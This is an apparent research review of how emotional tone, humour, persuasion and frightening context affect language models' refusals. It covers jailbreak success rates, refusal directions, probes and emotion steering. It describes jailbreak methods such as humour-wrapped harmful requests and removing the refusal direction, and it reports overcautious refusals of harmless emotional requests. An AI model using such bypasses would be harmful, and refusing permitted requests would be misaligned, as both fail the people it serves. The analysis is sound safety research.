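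Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that persuasion had a much weaker effect than in the team's 2025 study of older models. Persuasion raised compliance by an average of 16 percentage points across the seven principles, compared with roughly 40 in the earlier study. But the earlier study used a smaller model without reasoning and an easier request (to insult the user), so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much newer safety training has helped.

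### Humour

Humour is the closest thing to cheerfulness that researchers have tested in detail. In *Bypassing Safety Guardrails in LLMs Using Humor*, Cisneros-Velarde (2025) placed harmful requests, word for word, in four versions of a fixed humorous context that differed in who supposedly needed the answer. The study tested three collections of requests on four open-weight models released between 2023 and early 2025. Attack success was higher with humour in 42 of the 48 comparisons.

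The table gives the results for the 520 requests in AdvBench. Each range covers the four versions.

| Model | Request alone | With humour | With the humorous wording removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.2% | 18.7–56.5% | 0–3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5% | 11.4–31.7% | 0.6–1.4% |
| Mixtral | 21.7% | 16.5–41.5% | 1.4–3.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.7% | 1.9–6.0% | 1.5–4.4% |

The effect was very large in Gemma and small in Llama 3.3 70B. The two Llama models differ in both size and version, so the comparison doesn't show which difference made the larger one more resistant. Llama 3.3 70B was also the judge for every model, including itself, so systematic errors in its judgments could affect the comparison.

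To check whether the gain depended on humour, Cisneros-Velarde removed the humorous wording but kept the person or character who supposedly needed the answer. Nearly all of the gain disappeared, as the last column shows. This is useful evidence, but it probably overstates the effect of humour. In Mixtral, attack success fell far below the rate for the request alone, so the remaining context made the model refuse more. The removed wording also did more than convey amusement.

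The differences between the four versions are another reason for caution. All four used the same humorous wording, but the attack success rate on Gemma ranged from 19% when the user needed the answer to 57% when one of the more absurd characters did. An absurd character makes a request sound less serious, but it may also make the request sound like fiction, which can weaken refusals even without a cheerful tone.

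Adding more humour rarely helped. Cisneros-Velarde tried adding a joke to the original prompt, which beat the original in only 9 of 84 comparisons, and spreading a joke over several turns of conversation, which did so in 4 of 84. If models simply treated humour as evidence of harmlessness, more of it should have worked at least as well. Cisneros-Velarde suggests that too much humour distracts a model from the request.

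Cisneros-Velarde's explanation for the main result is that safety training included few humorous requests, so what the models had learned about refusing did not carry over to them. A model could fail to recognise a harmful request in an unfamiliar style without having learned that the style is safe. Testing harmless requests would help to separate these two explanations, but Cisneros-Velarde tested only unsafe ones. If models have learned to treat humour as a sign of harmlessness, they should also refuse fewer borderline but harmless requests when those requests are funny, whereas unfamiliarity alone gives no particular reason to expect this.

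### Frightening and calming context

The emotion can also come from text outside the user's request. In *FreakOut-LLM*, Kuznetsov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) put short texts in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. Five were frightening first-person stories about events such as a combat ambush, a hurricane or a home invasion. Six were relaxing scenes, such as a beach or an autumn walk. Two were neutral texts of similar length, one about legislatures and one about vacuum cleaners. Ten models then received the 520 AdvBench requests with their original wording.

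| Text in the system prompt | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.81% |
| Neutral | 1.58% |
| Relaxing | 1.61% |
| Frightening | 2.61% |

The relaxing texts directly tested the effect of pleasant, low-arousal context and made no measurable difference. A model that treated pleasantness as a sign of harmlessness should have given more harmful answers after them. The frightening texts raised attack success, although a model that associated unpleasant wording with harm should have become more cautious.

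Attack success rose by one percentage point, which the abstract describes as a 65% increase. The rise was largest in Qwen3-8B, where the rate tripled from 1.25% to 3.77%. In the older Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 2.25 points from a higher starting level. Of the five commercial models, all from 2025, Mistral Medium 3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash showed significant increases, while GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did not.

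The frightening stories differ from the others in topic as well as emotion. Most describe violence or physical danger, and a model that has just processed an account of a battle may respond differently to a violent request whether or not the account is frightening. A calm military history of the same battle would have been a useful control. The main statistical test also treats all 26,000 responses in the frightening condition as independent, though they come from the same 520 requests repeated with five stories. The evidence for an effect is therefore weaker than the very small p-values suggest.

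Kuznetsov and colleagues also tried to measure the emotional state that each story induced. They used standard questionnaires for anxiety, depression and stress, and calculated the probability that five open-weight models assigned to the distressed answers. They don't claim that the models feel anything. Across 22 texts, those with higher distress scores also had higher attack success, with correlations of at least 0.70.

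Much of the correlation between stress scores and attack success may reflect the difference between two separate clusters, the frightening texts and all the rest. Among the frightening stories, the military one had the highest average stress score but the lowest attack success. The scores therefore add little to the finding that frightening stories raised attack success.

### Emotion in front of harmless requests

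None of these experiments on tone measured how often models refuse harmless requests, but *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested both harmless and harmful ones. The researchers collected 512 requests from four public test sets and added a first-person sentence about the user's feelings before each, leaving the request unchanged. Human annotators and GPT-4o reviewed a sample to check that the added sentence sounded natural and didn't change the request's purpose or risk. The table shows the results for the half of the requests set aside for validation.

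| Model | Harmless requests refused: plain | Harmless requests refused: emotional | Harmful requests answered: plain | Harmful requests answered: emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.2% | 21.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.3% | 22.9% | 1.6% | 0.5% |

Emotional sentences made both models refuse harmless requests more often but didn't make them answer harmful ones more often. Sometimes a model offered reassurance and never did the task. A user who mentions being upset and then asks an ordinary question might get sympathy but no answer.

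Llama's increase of four percentage points is small, amounting to only about five of the 128 harmless requests in the validation set. Qwen's increase is much larger, but its size depends on how the responses are counted. When Miao and colleagues sorted the responses to the 128 emotional requests into answers and non-answers, they classed only 18 of Qwen's, or 14%, as non-answers.

Kuznetsov and colleagues also tested both models and found that frightening stories made them answer more harmful requests. The two findings are compatible because a sentence from the user differs from a long story in the system prompt, and the stories raised attack success in these models by only 2 to 3 percentage points. A change that small would be about three of the 128 harmful requests in the validation set, too few to detect reliably.

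For harmless requests, the experiment by Miao and colleagues comes close to the equal-content test, because the task stays the same and refusals still increase. However, they compared each emotional version with the bare request and did not include a control with a neutral sentence in front. The results for gpt-oss and for praise suggest that an added sentence can make a model more reluctant even when the sentence expresses no particular emotion.

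## The refusal direction and what it may be measuring

These experiments on tone looked only at models' replies. If a sad sentence makes a model refuse a harmless request, we can't tell from the reply whether the model mistook it for a harmful one or refused for some other reason. Some researchers have therefore looked at the calculations inside the model.

### Activations and directions

A language model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers, called activations, and revises them in a series of layers. Qwen3-4B, a small model, has 36 layers and keeps 2,560 numbers for each token. The activations for the last token of a prompt carry information about the whole request, because attention moves information there from earlier tokens. Researchers often read the activations at that token, just before the model begins its reply.

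A list of 2,560 numbers marks a point in a space with 2,560 dimensions, just as two numbers mark a point on a map. A direction in this space leads from one region to another, for example from harmless requests to harmful ones. To score a request along a direction, researchers multiply each of the request's numbers by the matching number in the direction and add up the results. Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts such as sentiment and truth as directions.

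Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one that controls refusal. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations on 128 harmful instructions and subtracted the average on 128 harmless ones:

r = (1/|H|) Σ a(x) − (1/|B|) Σ a(x)

The first sum is over the harmful set H and the second is over the harmless set B. The sizes of these sets are |H| and |B|, and a(x) is the list of activations for instruction x. The researchers calculated r at every layer and at several token positions after the instruction. The refusal direction is the version of r that controlled refusal best when they tested it on further examples.

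Adding the refusal direction to the models' activations as they ran made them refuse harmless instructions. One model that would normally list the health benefits of yoga declined to do so, on the grounds that the information could be dangerous. Removing the direction made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful instructions and give unsafe answers.

The direction clearly influences refusal in these models. But the harmful instructions came from four safety test collections and the harmless ones from Alpaca. The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets, whether or not it is related to harm.

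### How tone could enter the direction

Suppose a model represented each request with two numbers, harm (0 or 1) and pleasantness (−1 to 1). In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, 90% of the harmful requests sounded grim and 90% of the harmless ones sounded pleasant. If grim requests score −1 and pleasant ones score 1, the harmful requests average (1, −0.8) and the harmless ones (0, 0.8). The difference of means is (1, −1.6), which gives pleasantness more weight than harm.

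The table shows the scores of four requests along this direction. The last column uses a direction from balanced training sets, in which harmful and harmless requests are equally pleasant on average. This makes the pleasantness component zero, so the direction is (1, 0).

| Request | Harm, pleasantness | Score, unbalanced sets | Score, balanced sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim and harmful | (1, −0.8) | 2.28 | 1 |
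| Pleasant and harmful | (1, 0.8) | −0.28 | 1 |
| Grim and harmless | (0, −0.8) | 1.28 | 0 |
| Pleasant and harmless | (0, 0.8) | −1.28 | 0 |

If we used the unbalanced score to measure harm, we would rank the gardener's question about dying tomatoes as more harmful than the cheerful request for fake café reviews. This doesn't happen with balanced sets.

The example illustrates a possibility that still has to be tested in real models. Even if a real refusal direction did include tone, that wouldn't prove the model's refusals depend on it. Suppose the imaginary model ignores pleasantness and refuses whenever harm is above 0.5. Adding (1, −1.6) to the pleasant harmless request moves it to (1, −0.8), so the model refuses. Removing the direction from the grim harmful request leaves it at about (0.36, 0.22), so the model answers. The direction passes both tests, even though its larger component,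 tone, plays no part in the model's refusals.

The mixture would be visible in requests whose tone doesn't match their content. After the same removal, the pleasant harmful request has a harm value of 1.08, and the model still refuses it. Researchers could therefore check whether a real refusal direction controls refusal equally well for pleasant and grim requests.

### Checks on real refusal directions

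In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) tested whether differences between the two prompt sets affect the refusal direction. They took harmful instructions from AdvBench and replaced only the harmful action and its object with harmless ones. In one example, a tutorial on picking a front-door lock became one on drafting a weekly meal plan. They calculated one direction from 64 such pairs and another from separately collected sets. When applied at equal strength, the direction from the pairs changed Qwen3-4B's refusals more than the other did.

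This suggests that the usual direction includes dataset differences that have little effect on refusal. The comparison somewhat favours the paired direction, because the researchers built the test requests the same way as the pairs. The comparison also does not balance tone, since a meal plan has more pleasant connotations than a burglary.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) checked this more directly in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*. They used short texts labelled with emotions to find two directions in a model's activations, one for valence and one for arousal, which together define a plane. A refusal direction calculated by the method of Arditi and colleagues lay at 86.5° to this plane, where 90° would mean no overlap. The part within the plane pointed towards unpleasant valence, as in the two-number example, but it made up only about 6% of the direction's length, compared with 85% for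 pleasantness in the example.

So this refusal direction overlaps little with the directions that represent valence and arousal in emotional texts. But the model may represent the tone of a request differently, and valence and arousal don't fully describe politeness or hostility. Emotion could also still affect refusal despite the small overlap, since Sun and colleagues changed refusal rates by steering along the valence and arousal directions.

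### What classifiers trained on activations learn

Other researchers train a simple classifier, known as a probe, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones from the model's activations. Probes often achieve near-perfect accuracy, but *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that they had mostly learned surface patterns, so their accuracy may not show that models represent harm clearly.

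In one study, probes for Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models were at least 98% accurate on new examples from the datasets used to train the probes. Probes trained on one harmful dataset and tested on AdvBench detected between 0.4% and 43% of its harmful requests. A much simpler classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on the familiar datasets, so high accuracy there doesn't require any understanding of harm.

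For a more controlled test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each request with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "how to forge a passport" might become "how to frame a passport". A probe that had learned to detect harm should classify the new version as harmless. GPT-4o then paraphrased these harmless versions to change their instructional phrasing. The table gives the share of requests that the probes classified correctly after training with Alpaca as the harmless set.

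| Model and test set | Original | Harmless words, same structure | Harmless words, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B, HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

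The probes classified most of the harmless versions as harmful until the phrasing changed. They also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless questions, which suggests that triggering wording is a second cue.

The recovery after paraphrasing is weaker evidence than the drop before it, because a probe that labelled anything unfamiliar as harmless would also score well on harmless paraphrases. Paraphrasing the original harmful requests in the same way would have shown whether the probes still labelled them harmful. Some of the replacements were also odd, because GPT-4o was instructed to choose harmless words that looked or sounded like the originals.

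These results concern the probes, not the models' own refusals. When asked directly whether requests were harmful, the three models in the table answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time. Their activations must therefore contain enough information to judge harmfulness more accurately than the probes did. Probes were about as accurate on base models, so their accuracy is weak evidence of what safety training adds.

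A difference of means has the same weakness as a probe, because both pick up whatever separates the two sets of examples. The evidence for the refusal direction is stronger, since adding or removing it changes what the model does. Wang and colleagues did not examine emotional tone as a cue, but a probe could learn it in the same way if tone differed between the datasets.

### Separate signals for harmfulness and refusal

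If a model can judge harm correctly, it may represent harmfulness separately from its tendency to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this by reading activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the markers that the chat format adds after the request.

They first located two groups of activations, one from harmful requests that the model refused and one from harmless requests that it answered. They then compared the model's mistakes with these groups. At the end of the request, activations for harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to the harmful group, and activations for harmless requests that it refused lay closer to the harmless group. At the end of the prompt, activations instead lay closer to the group that had received the same kind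 of response.

Zhao and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction from the activations at the end of the request. Adding it to harmless requests made models refuse them, just as adding the refusal direction did. Yet the two directions had little in common, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2.

To distinguish the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions, the researchers asked models whether a request could cause harm and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a harmless request, a model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

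The second result is ambiguous because "No" is both the correct answer and a word that sounds like a refusal. The result is clearer for harmful requests, where adding the refusal direction changed the normal answer from "Certainly" to "No", which amounts to denying that the request is harmful. A direction that represented harm should have had the opposite effect. In a forum discussion, Zhao and colleagues explained that the refusal direction seems to elicit the words models use to refuse, and may not represent a decision to decline.

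The harmfulness direction can also pick up surface cues. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) calculated a similar direction at the last token of each instruction. 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones, so the direction partly reflected how the instructions ended. The researchers stopped using it as a comparison for the refusal direction. A difference in tone could influence a harmfulness direction in the same way.

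### Two ways to answer a harmful request

A model can answer a harmful request because it doesn't detect the harm, or because it detects the harm but doesn't refuse. Learning to treat pleasant wording as a sign of harmlessness should cause the first failure. Tone may also cause the second, by weakening refusal without making the request seem less harmful to the model.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found both patterns in successful attacks. They measured harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families and found that the two were most distinct in the later layers. Under one kind of attack, the harmfulness signal stayed high while the refusal signal fell. Another kind lowered both, so the requests resembled harmless ones. Under a third, the refusal signal was high and the harmfulness signal low, but the models answered anyway, so a high refusal signal before the reply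 doesn't guarantee a refusal. In all three cases, signs of harmfulness appeared or grew stronger once the model was writing its answer.

Persuasive requests often seem to cause the second failure. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that classifies a request by whether the model's activations are closer to those for harmful or harmless requests. It caught 75% of the persuasive harmful requests that Qwen2 had failed to refuse, while Llama Guard 3 caught 17.8%. In most of these cases, then, Qwen2's activations still resembled those for harmful requests. Persuasion usually adds arguments as well as changing the tone, so this result doesn't show what tone would do alone.

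The same distinction applies to false refusals. Miao and colleagues found that a sentence about the user's feelings made Qwen3-8B refuse more harmless requests. The sentence may have made the requests seem harmful to the model, or it may have raised only the refusal signal. Comparing the harmfulness and refusal signals with and without the sentence would help tell these explanations apart, provided the researchers had balanced the tone of the prompts used to find the directions.

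The best repair also depends on which failure occurs. If a model doesn't register harm in cheerful requests, it may need training examples that teach it to do so. If it registers the harm and answers anyway, strengthening the connection between its harm and refusal signals may be more useful. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models to make both signals rise together on harmful requests and stay low on harmless ones. Average attack success fell to about a fifth of its original level in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and false refusals fell too. The training also included ordinary examples of refusals, so the new connection may not account for the whole improvement.

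### More than one refusal direction

Later studies have questioned whether only one direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for sets of perpendicular directions where each direction, and any mix of them with positive weights, controls refusal. It found sets of up to five directions in every model tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

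Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. These included refusals of hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for safety and content policy were more similar to one another than to the rest. This may be why Zhao and colleagues, who compared only categories of harm, found refusal directions fairly consistent across them.

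Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. Models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, until they refused nearly everything. The style of refusal differed, with some directions producing moral objections and others producing short replies saying that the request was unclear. Joad and colleagues also broke the activations down into smaller features and found that all the kinds of refusal shared a core of features, while other features were specific to particular styles and topics.

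Removing the directions produced larger differences. In Gemma, removing any one of the 11 turned at most 14% of the refusals of harmful prompts into answers. Removing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned 81% into answers. A single direction can therefore be enough to cause refusal even when the model's refusals also depend on other things.

Itai and colleagues found a similar overlap between different reasons for not answering. They calculated separate directions for ambiguous questions, questions beyond the model's knowledge and harmful requests. Steering along one direction also affected the other kinds of non-answer. An increase along a refusal direction might therefore mean that the model represents a request as unclear rather than harmful.

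Emotional requests can change what kind of non-answer a model gives, as well as how often it gives one. A measurement of tone's effect that uses a refusal direction calculated from blunt refusals of criminal requests might therefore miss replies that offer only reassurance, like some of those Miao and colleagues recorded.

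## How representations of emotion raise or lower refusal

Researchers can change the emotion represented inside a model without changing the request. They do this by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the model's activations while it runs. If refusals then rise or fall, the wording of the request can't be the cause.

### Finding valence and arousal in a model

Sun and colleagues found valence and arousal directions that barely overlap with the refusal direction. They started from 211,225 texts labelled as neutral or with one or more of 27 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the texts that had only that label, then subtracted the average for neutral texts, much as other researchers compute the refusal direction. This gave 27 emotion vectors.

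Next, they had the model rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal on scales from −1 to 1. It rated joy 0.90 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, and sadness −0.80 and −0.60. The researchers used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the coefficients small, to find the direction along which the emotion vectors best matched the valence ratings. They found a second direction for arousal, at right angles to the first.

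The valence axis is better established than the arousal axis. When the researchers placed 44,728 English words along each axis, the positions correlated with human ratings at 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. Arousal may be hard to judge from a word without context. The researchers also steered the model while it answered neutral prompts and had another model score the replies from 1 to 5. Steering along the valence axis raised the valence of the replies by up to 0.75 points and lowered it by up to 0.73. Steering along the arousal axis raised arousal by 0.50 but lowered it by 0.16.

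### Steering along the two axes

To test refusal, Sun and colleagues added each axis to the activations at every layer and token. They used harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless questions from OKTest and XSTest, and classified the replies with WildGuard.

Arousal had the steadier effect. At a strength of +0.30, Llama's refusals on HarmBench fell from 86.5% to 59.5%, and at −0.30 they rose to 93.5%. Lower arousal also made the model refuse more harmless questions. At −0.45, refusals rose from 20% to 86% on OKTest and from 8% to 86% on XSTest.

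On XSTest, steering valence towards unpleasantness at −0.3 raised refusals from 8% to 55%, and steering it towards pleasantness at +0.3 lowered them to 2%. Both changes are in the direction expected if the model used tone as a shortcut for judging harmlessness. The direction of the effect was less consistent on the other two tests.

The largest effects are the least reliable, because strong steering damages the model's output. At strengths up to 0.20, under 2% of replies were garbled. At 0.45, the share was between 29% and 71% for arousal, and between 84% and 94% for steering towards unpleasant valence. The 86% refusal rates on harmless questions and the fall in HarmBench refusals to about 5% at +0.45 therefore come from a model that often wrote nonsense. The effect was much smaller in the range where the output stayed coherent. HarmBench refusals fell from 90.0% at −0.10 to 82.5% at +0.10,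 while accuracy on a set of mathematics problems stayed within one percentage point of normal.

As a control, the researchers steered along nine random directions, and refusals stayed within 2 to 3 points of normal. Steering by the same amount in an arbitrary direction therefore doesn't have this effect. This is puzzling, though, because some of the random directions lay in the plane formed by valence and arousal. Any direction in that plane is a mixture of the two, so it ought to share some of their effect.

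Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B needed steering strengths about seven times as large. At +0.45, each model's refusal rate fell by only two or three points from its normal 89.5%. At +3.0, both refused 67.0% of the HarmBench requests, but 17% of Qwen3-8B's replies were garbled, compared with 0.5% of Qwen3-14B's. The Qwen3-14B results are therefore the clearest evidence that steering along the arousal axis can lower refusal without garbling a model's replies.

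### Joy can raise refusal

Sun and colleagues also steered Llama with six of the original emotion vectors: anger, disgust, excitement, fear, joy and sadness. All six raised the refusal rate on HarmBench. At a strength of 0.20, joy raised it from 86.5% to 95.5%, almost as much as sadness, which raised it to 96.0%.

The researchers attribute the strength of these effects to the mix of valence and arousal in each emotion vector. That mix doesn't explain the direction of the effects, because the model rated joy and excitement as both pleasant and highly activated, so by the arousal results they should have lowered refusal.

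Each emotion vector is a difference from neutral text, so all six contain whatever emotional texts have in common. Before fitting the two axes, the researchers removed this shared part by subtracting the average of the emotion vectors. If emotional language of any kind makes Llama more likely to refuse, the joy vector could raise refusal even though the axes predict the opposite. This explanation would also fit Miao and colleagues' finding that sentences about the user's feelings made models refuse more harmless requests.

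By contrast, the older *Representation Engineering* (2023) reported that raising happiness inside LLaMA-2-Chat could make the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. The two experiments used different models and methods of finding the emotion, so the effect of happiness may depend on either. Neither result supports a general rule that pleasant emotion lowers refusal.

### Lexical mediation

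Sun and colleagues propose an account they call lexical mediation to explain why a direction derived from emotional texts affects refusal. Words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "can't", have different emotional associations from words typical of compliance, such as "sure" and "here". Steering towards an emotion makes the words associated with it more likely, and a reply that opens with a refusal word usually goes on to refuse.

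Llama's replies depend on a few stock openings. The researchers identified 21 such words, some typical of refusal and some of compliance. "I can't" appeared in 77.1% of Llama's refusals and none of its compliant replies, while "Here" appeared in 19.1% of the compliant ones.

The mechanism is easiest to see at the model's last step, when it gives each possible next word a score. Leaving out some details, the score of word w is u_w · h, where h is the list of activations and u_w is a fixed vector for that word. Adding a direction d at strength α changes the log-odds of a refusal word r against a compliance word c by

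α (u_r − u_c) · d

If refusal words lie further along d than compliance words, steering along d makes refusal more likely, whatever the user asked for.

Measured probabilities followed this pattern on HarmBench when the researchers steered along the arousal axis.

| Strength along the arousal axis | Probability of opening with a refusal word | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 96.8% | 93.5% |
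| −0.10 | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| None | 89.6% | 86.5% |
| +0.10 | 86.0% | 82.5% |
| +0.30 | 65.4% | 59.5% |

At +0.30, the log-odds of a refusal word fell by 5.63 on average, which divides the odds by about 280. If the odds of opening with a refusal word are normally 10,000 to 1, they fall to about 36 to 1, and the model will almost certainly still refuse. If they are normally 100 to 1, they fall to about 1 to 3, and the model will probably answer. Emotion would then matter most for requests the model was already less certain to refuse, as in the likelihood-ratio example.

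The positions of the words fit the lexical mediation account less well. On average, refusal words had a valence of −0.011 and an arousal of −0.007, while compliance words had a valence of 0.012 and an arousal near zero, so the two groups differ about three times as much in valence as in arousal. If steering affected refusal only through its direct effect on word scores, valence should control refusal better than arousal, but in the steering experiments arousal controlled it better. Steering also acts on every earlier layer, where it could affect refusal in other ways, and Sun and colleagues don't claim that lexical mediation is the only mechanism.

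### Freezing the scores of refusal words

To test whether these words causally affect refusal, Sun and colleagues recorded the scores of the 21 words at the start of the reply and held them at those values for every later word, which they call clamping. Without any steering, this cut refusals from 86.5% to 26.0%. Clamping 21 random words left refusals at 86.5%. The researchers conclude that a refusal depends on the model's ability to keep adjusting the scores of these words as it writes.

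The control with random words is weaker than it looks, because most random words have very low scores and clamping them would change nothing. A word like "I" has a very high score at the start of a refusal, and clamping it there would keep pushing "I" into the middle of later sentences. Clamping may therefore have reduced refusals partly by spoiling the text. Clamping other words with equally high starting scores would have been a fairer comparison.

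Clamping also didn't remove the effect of steering, although the paper says the effect collapsed. Without clamping, steering at −0.10 raised refusals by 3.5 points, from 86.5% to 90.0%. With the words clamped, it raised them by 18 points, from 26.0% to 44.0%. The frozen scores may already have reflected the steering, so steering may still work through these words, but the test can't show that it works only through them.

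A smaller experiment disabled the individual neurons that most favoured refusal words. Disabling 50 of them lowered refusals by about 2%, and disabling 500 lowered them by about 5%. Disabling random neurons changed refusals by at most 0.5%. The selected neurons therefore contribute to refusal, but they account for little of the model's tendency to refuse.

### From steering back to emotional wording

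Sun and colleagues also used their axes to explain the effects of emotional prompts. They put 15 negative sentences, such as "Your friend Bob is sick", before the test requests. All 15 moved the model's activations towards unpleasantness and low arousal, and the sentence that moved them furthest raised refusals by 30%. The study did not compare these sentences with neutral ones, so the increase may not be due to emotion. Fixed phrases with little emotional content have also made some models refuse more.

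Valence and arousal alone can't fully explain the effects of tone. In Llama, anger and fear had similar valences (−0.67 and −0.70) and arousals (0.87 and 0.80). Yet in Panda and Rai's experiment, fearful versions of HarmBench requests drew harmful answers three times as often as angry versions. The rewrites changed more than emotion, but a gap this large between emotions with such similar values suggests that something else is involved, such as hostility or the reason a frightened user gives.

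Miao and colleagues tested this more directly by adding real emotional sentences to harmless requests and measuring the opening word of the response. The sentences roughly doubled the odds of a refusal word over a compliance word in Llama-3.1-8B and multiplied them by about 25 in Qwen3-8B. The activations also moved along a refusal direction. Harmful requests showed no consistent shift.

This supports the idea that emotional wording affects how a reply opens, but it doesn't show that arousal mediates the effect. Qwen3-8B reacted more strongly than Llama to emotional sentences and much less strongly to arousal steering, though strengths aren't strictly comparable between models. The single refusal direction explains little of the effect, since almost all of the change in the opening word remained when Miao and colleagues reversed the movement along that direction. Reversing the movement in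 a larger set of refusal-related features removed about a sixth of the change in Llama and a third in Qwen.

### How much the opening of a reply can decide

The opening of a reply can strongly affect whether a model refuses. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (October 2026), Wang, Dravid and colleagues supplied the first few tokens of the reply to each of the 450 XSTest prompts and let the base model Olmo-3-7B write the rest.

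An apologetic opening led the model to refuse both harmful prompts and harmless ones, including a question about stopping a Python process. Two other openings used the same everyday word and differed only in punctuation and spacing, but the model gave harmful responses to 42.4% of the harmful prompts with one and 0.2% with the other. The two openings hardly differ in emotional tone, so emotion can't explain the gap.

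The researchers trace such effects to the training data. The everyday word opened 83% of the synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning in one stage of Olmo's training. To test whether this association mattered, they replaced the word with "chicken" throughout that stage's data and retrained the model. On a set of mathematics problems, replies that began with "Chicken" were right 2.4% of the time with the original data and 37.2% of the time after the replacement.

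An opening can therefore influence a reply because of what followed it in training, whatever the word means. "Sorry" may lead to refusal because it so often precedes one, and its sad connotations may be incidental. However, the retraining experiment concerned reasoning, and Wang and colleagues did not run the equivalent test for refusal.

If emotion affects the first words of a model's response, it can change whether the model refuses without changing the model's judgement of harm. Even a small change in those words could decide the outcome. The model might then answer a cheerful request even though its activations represent the request as harmful.

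Sun and colleagues' results fit this possibility, since lower arousal raised refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. But steering could also have this effect by making every request seem more dangerous to the model. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to check whether steering changes the harmfulness signal that Zhao and colleagues found. Asking the steered model whether a request is harmful wouldn't be enough, because steering also changes the scores of the words "yes" and "no".

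### Emotion vectors that follow the meaning of a request

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) found that emotion can carry information about content. In the findings described so far, emotion seemed to be only a nuisance that shifted replies regardless of content. The researchers work at Anthropic and studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

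They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations on that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed patterns that were common in neutral conversations. As in Llama, the resulting vectors varied mainly in valence and arousal. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found a similar valence pattern in two small open-weight models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, so the pattern is not unique to Claude.

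To check that the vectors respond to more than emotional words, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote messages in which only a number changed. In one, the number was the dose of Tylenol, a painkiller, that a user reports taking for back pain. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the "afraid" vector grew stronger and the "calm" vector weaker as the dose became dangerous.

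In a second version, the user cheerfully says that all the pain is gone and asks for help getting more Tylenol. The researchers compared a dose of 1,000 milligrams with a life-threatening dose of 8,000. In the model's early layers, the "terrified" vector showed no clear difference between the two. Despite the user's cheerful tone, the vector was stronger for the dangerous dose in the later layers, especially just before the reply.

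Other tests showed the same progression from words to meaning. When a user wrote that they were not feeling an emotion, the vector for that emotion was active in the early layers but close to zero in the later ones. A tone shortcut that relied on early layers could be triggered by the mention of happiness even when the user said they were not happy, whereas later layers have the information to correct this error.

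Harmful requests with no hostile wording can also activate an emotion vector. In one test conversation, a user asked for features to keep young, low-income players engaged with a game with gambling-like elements. The "anger" vector rose as Claude reasoned that the request would exploit vulnerable people, and Claude then refused. The researchers chose this single example from conversations where the vector was strongly active. The vector was active on Claude's own written reasoning, which used words such as "exploit". The activation could result from recognising the harm and play no part in the refusal. Sofroniew and colleagues didn't test whether adding or removing anger changes how often the model refuses.

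### Preferences and sycophancy

They did test whether emotion vectors affect what the model prefers to do. They listed 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people of their savings, and had the model choose one from every pair. They used the choices to calculate an Elo score, the rating used in chess, for each activity. Being trusted scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping with the fraud scored 583.

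The more an activity activated the "blissful" vector, the higher it tended to score, with a correlation of 0.71. For "hostile", the correlation was −0.74. To test whether the vectors influenced the model's choices, the researchers steered it with them while it read half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the vectors that correlated most strongly with preference also had the largest effects.

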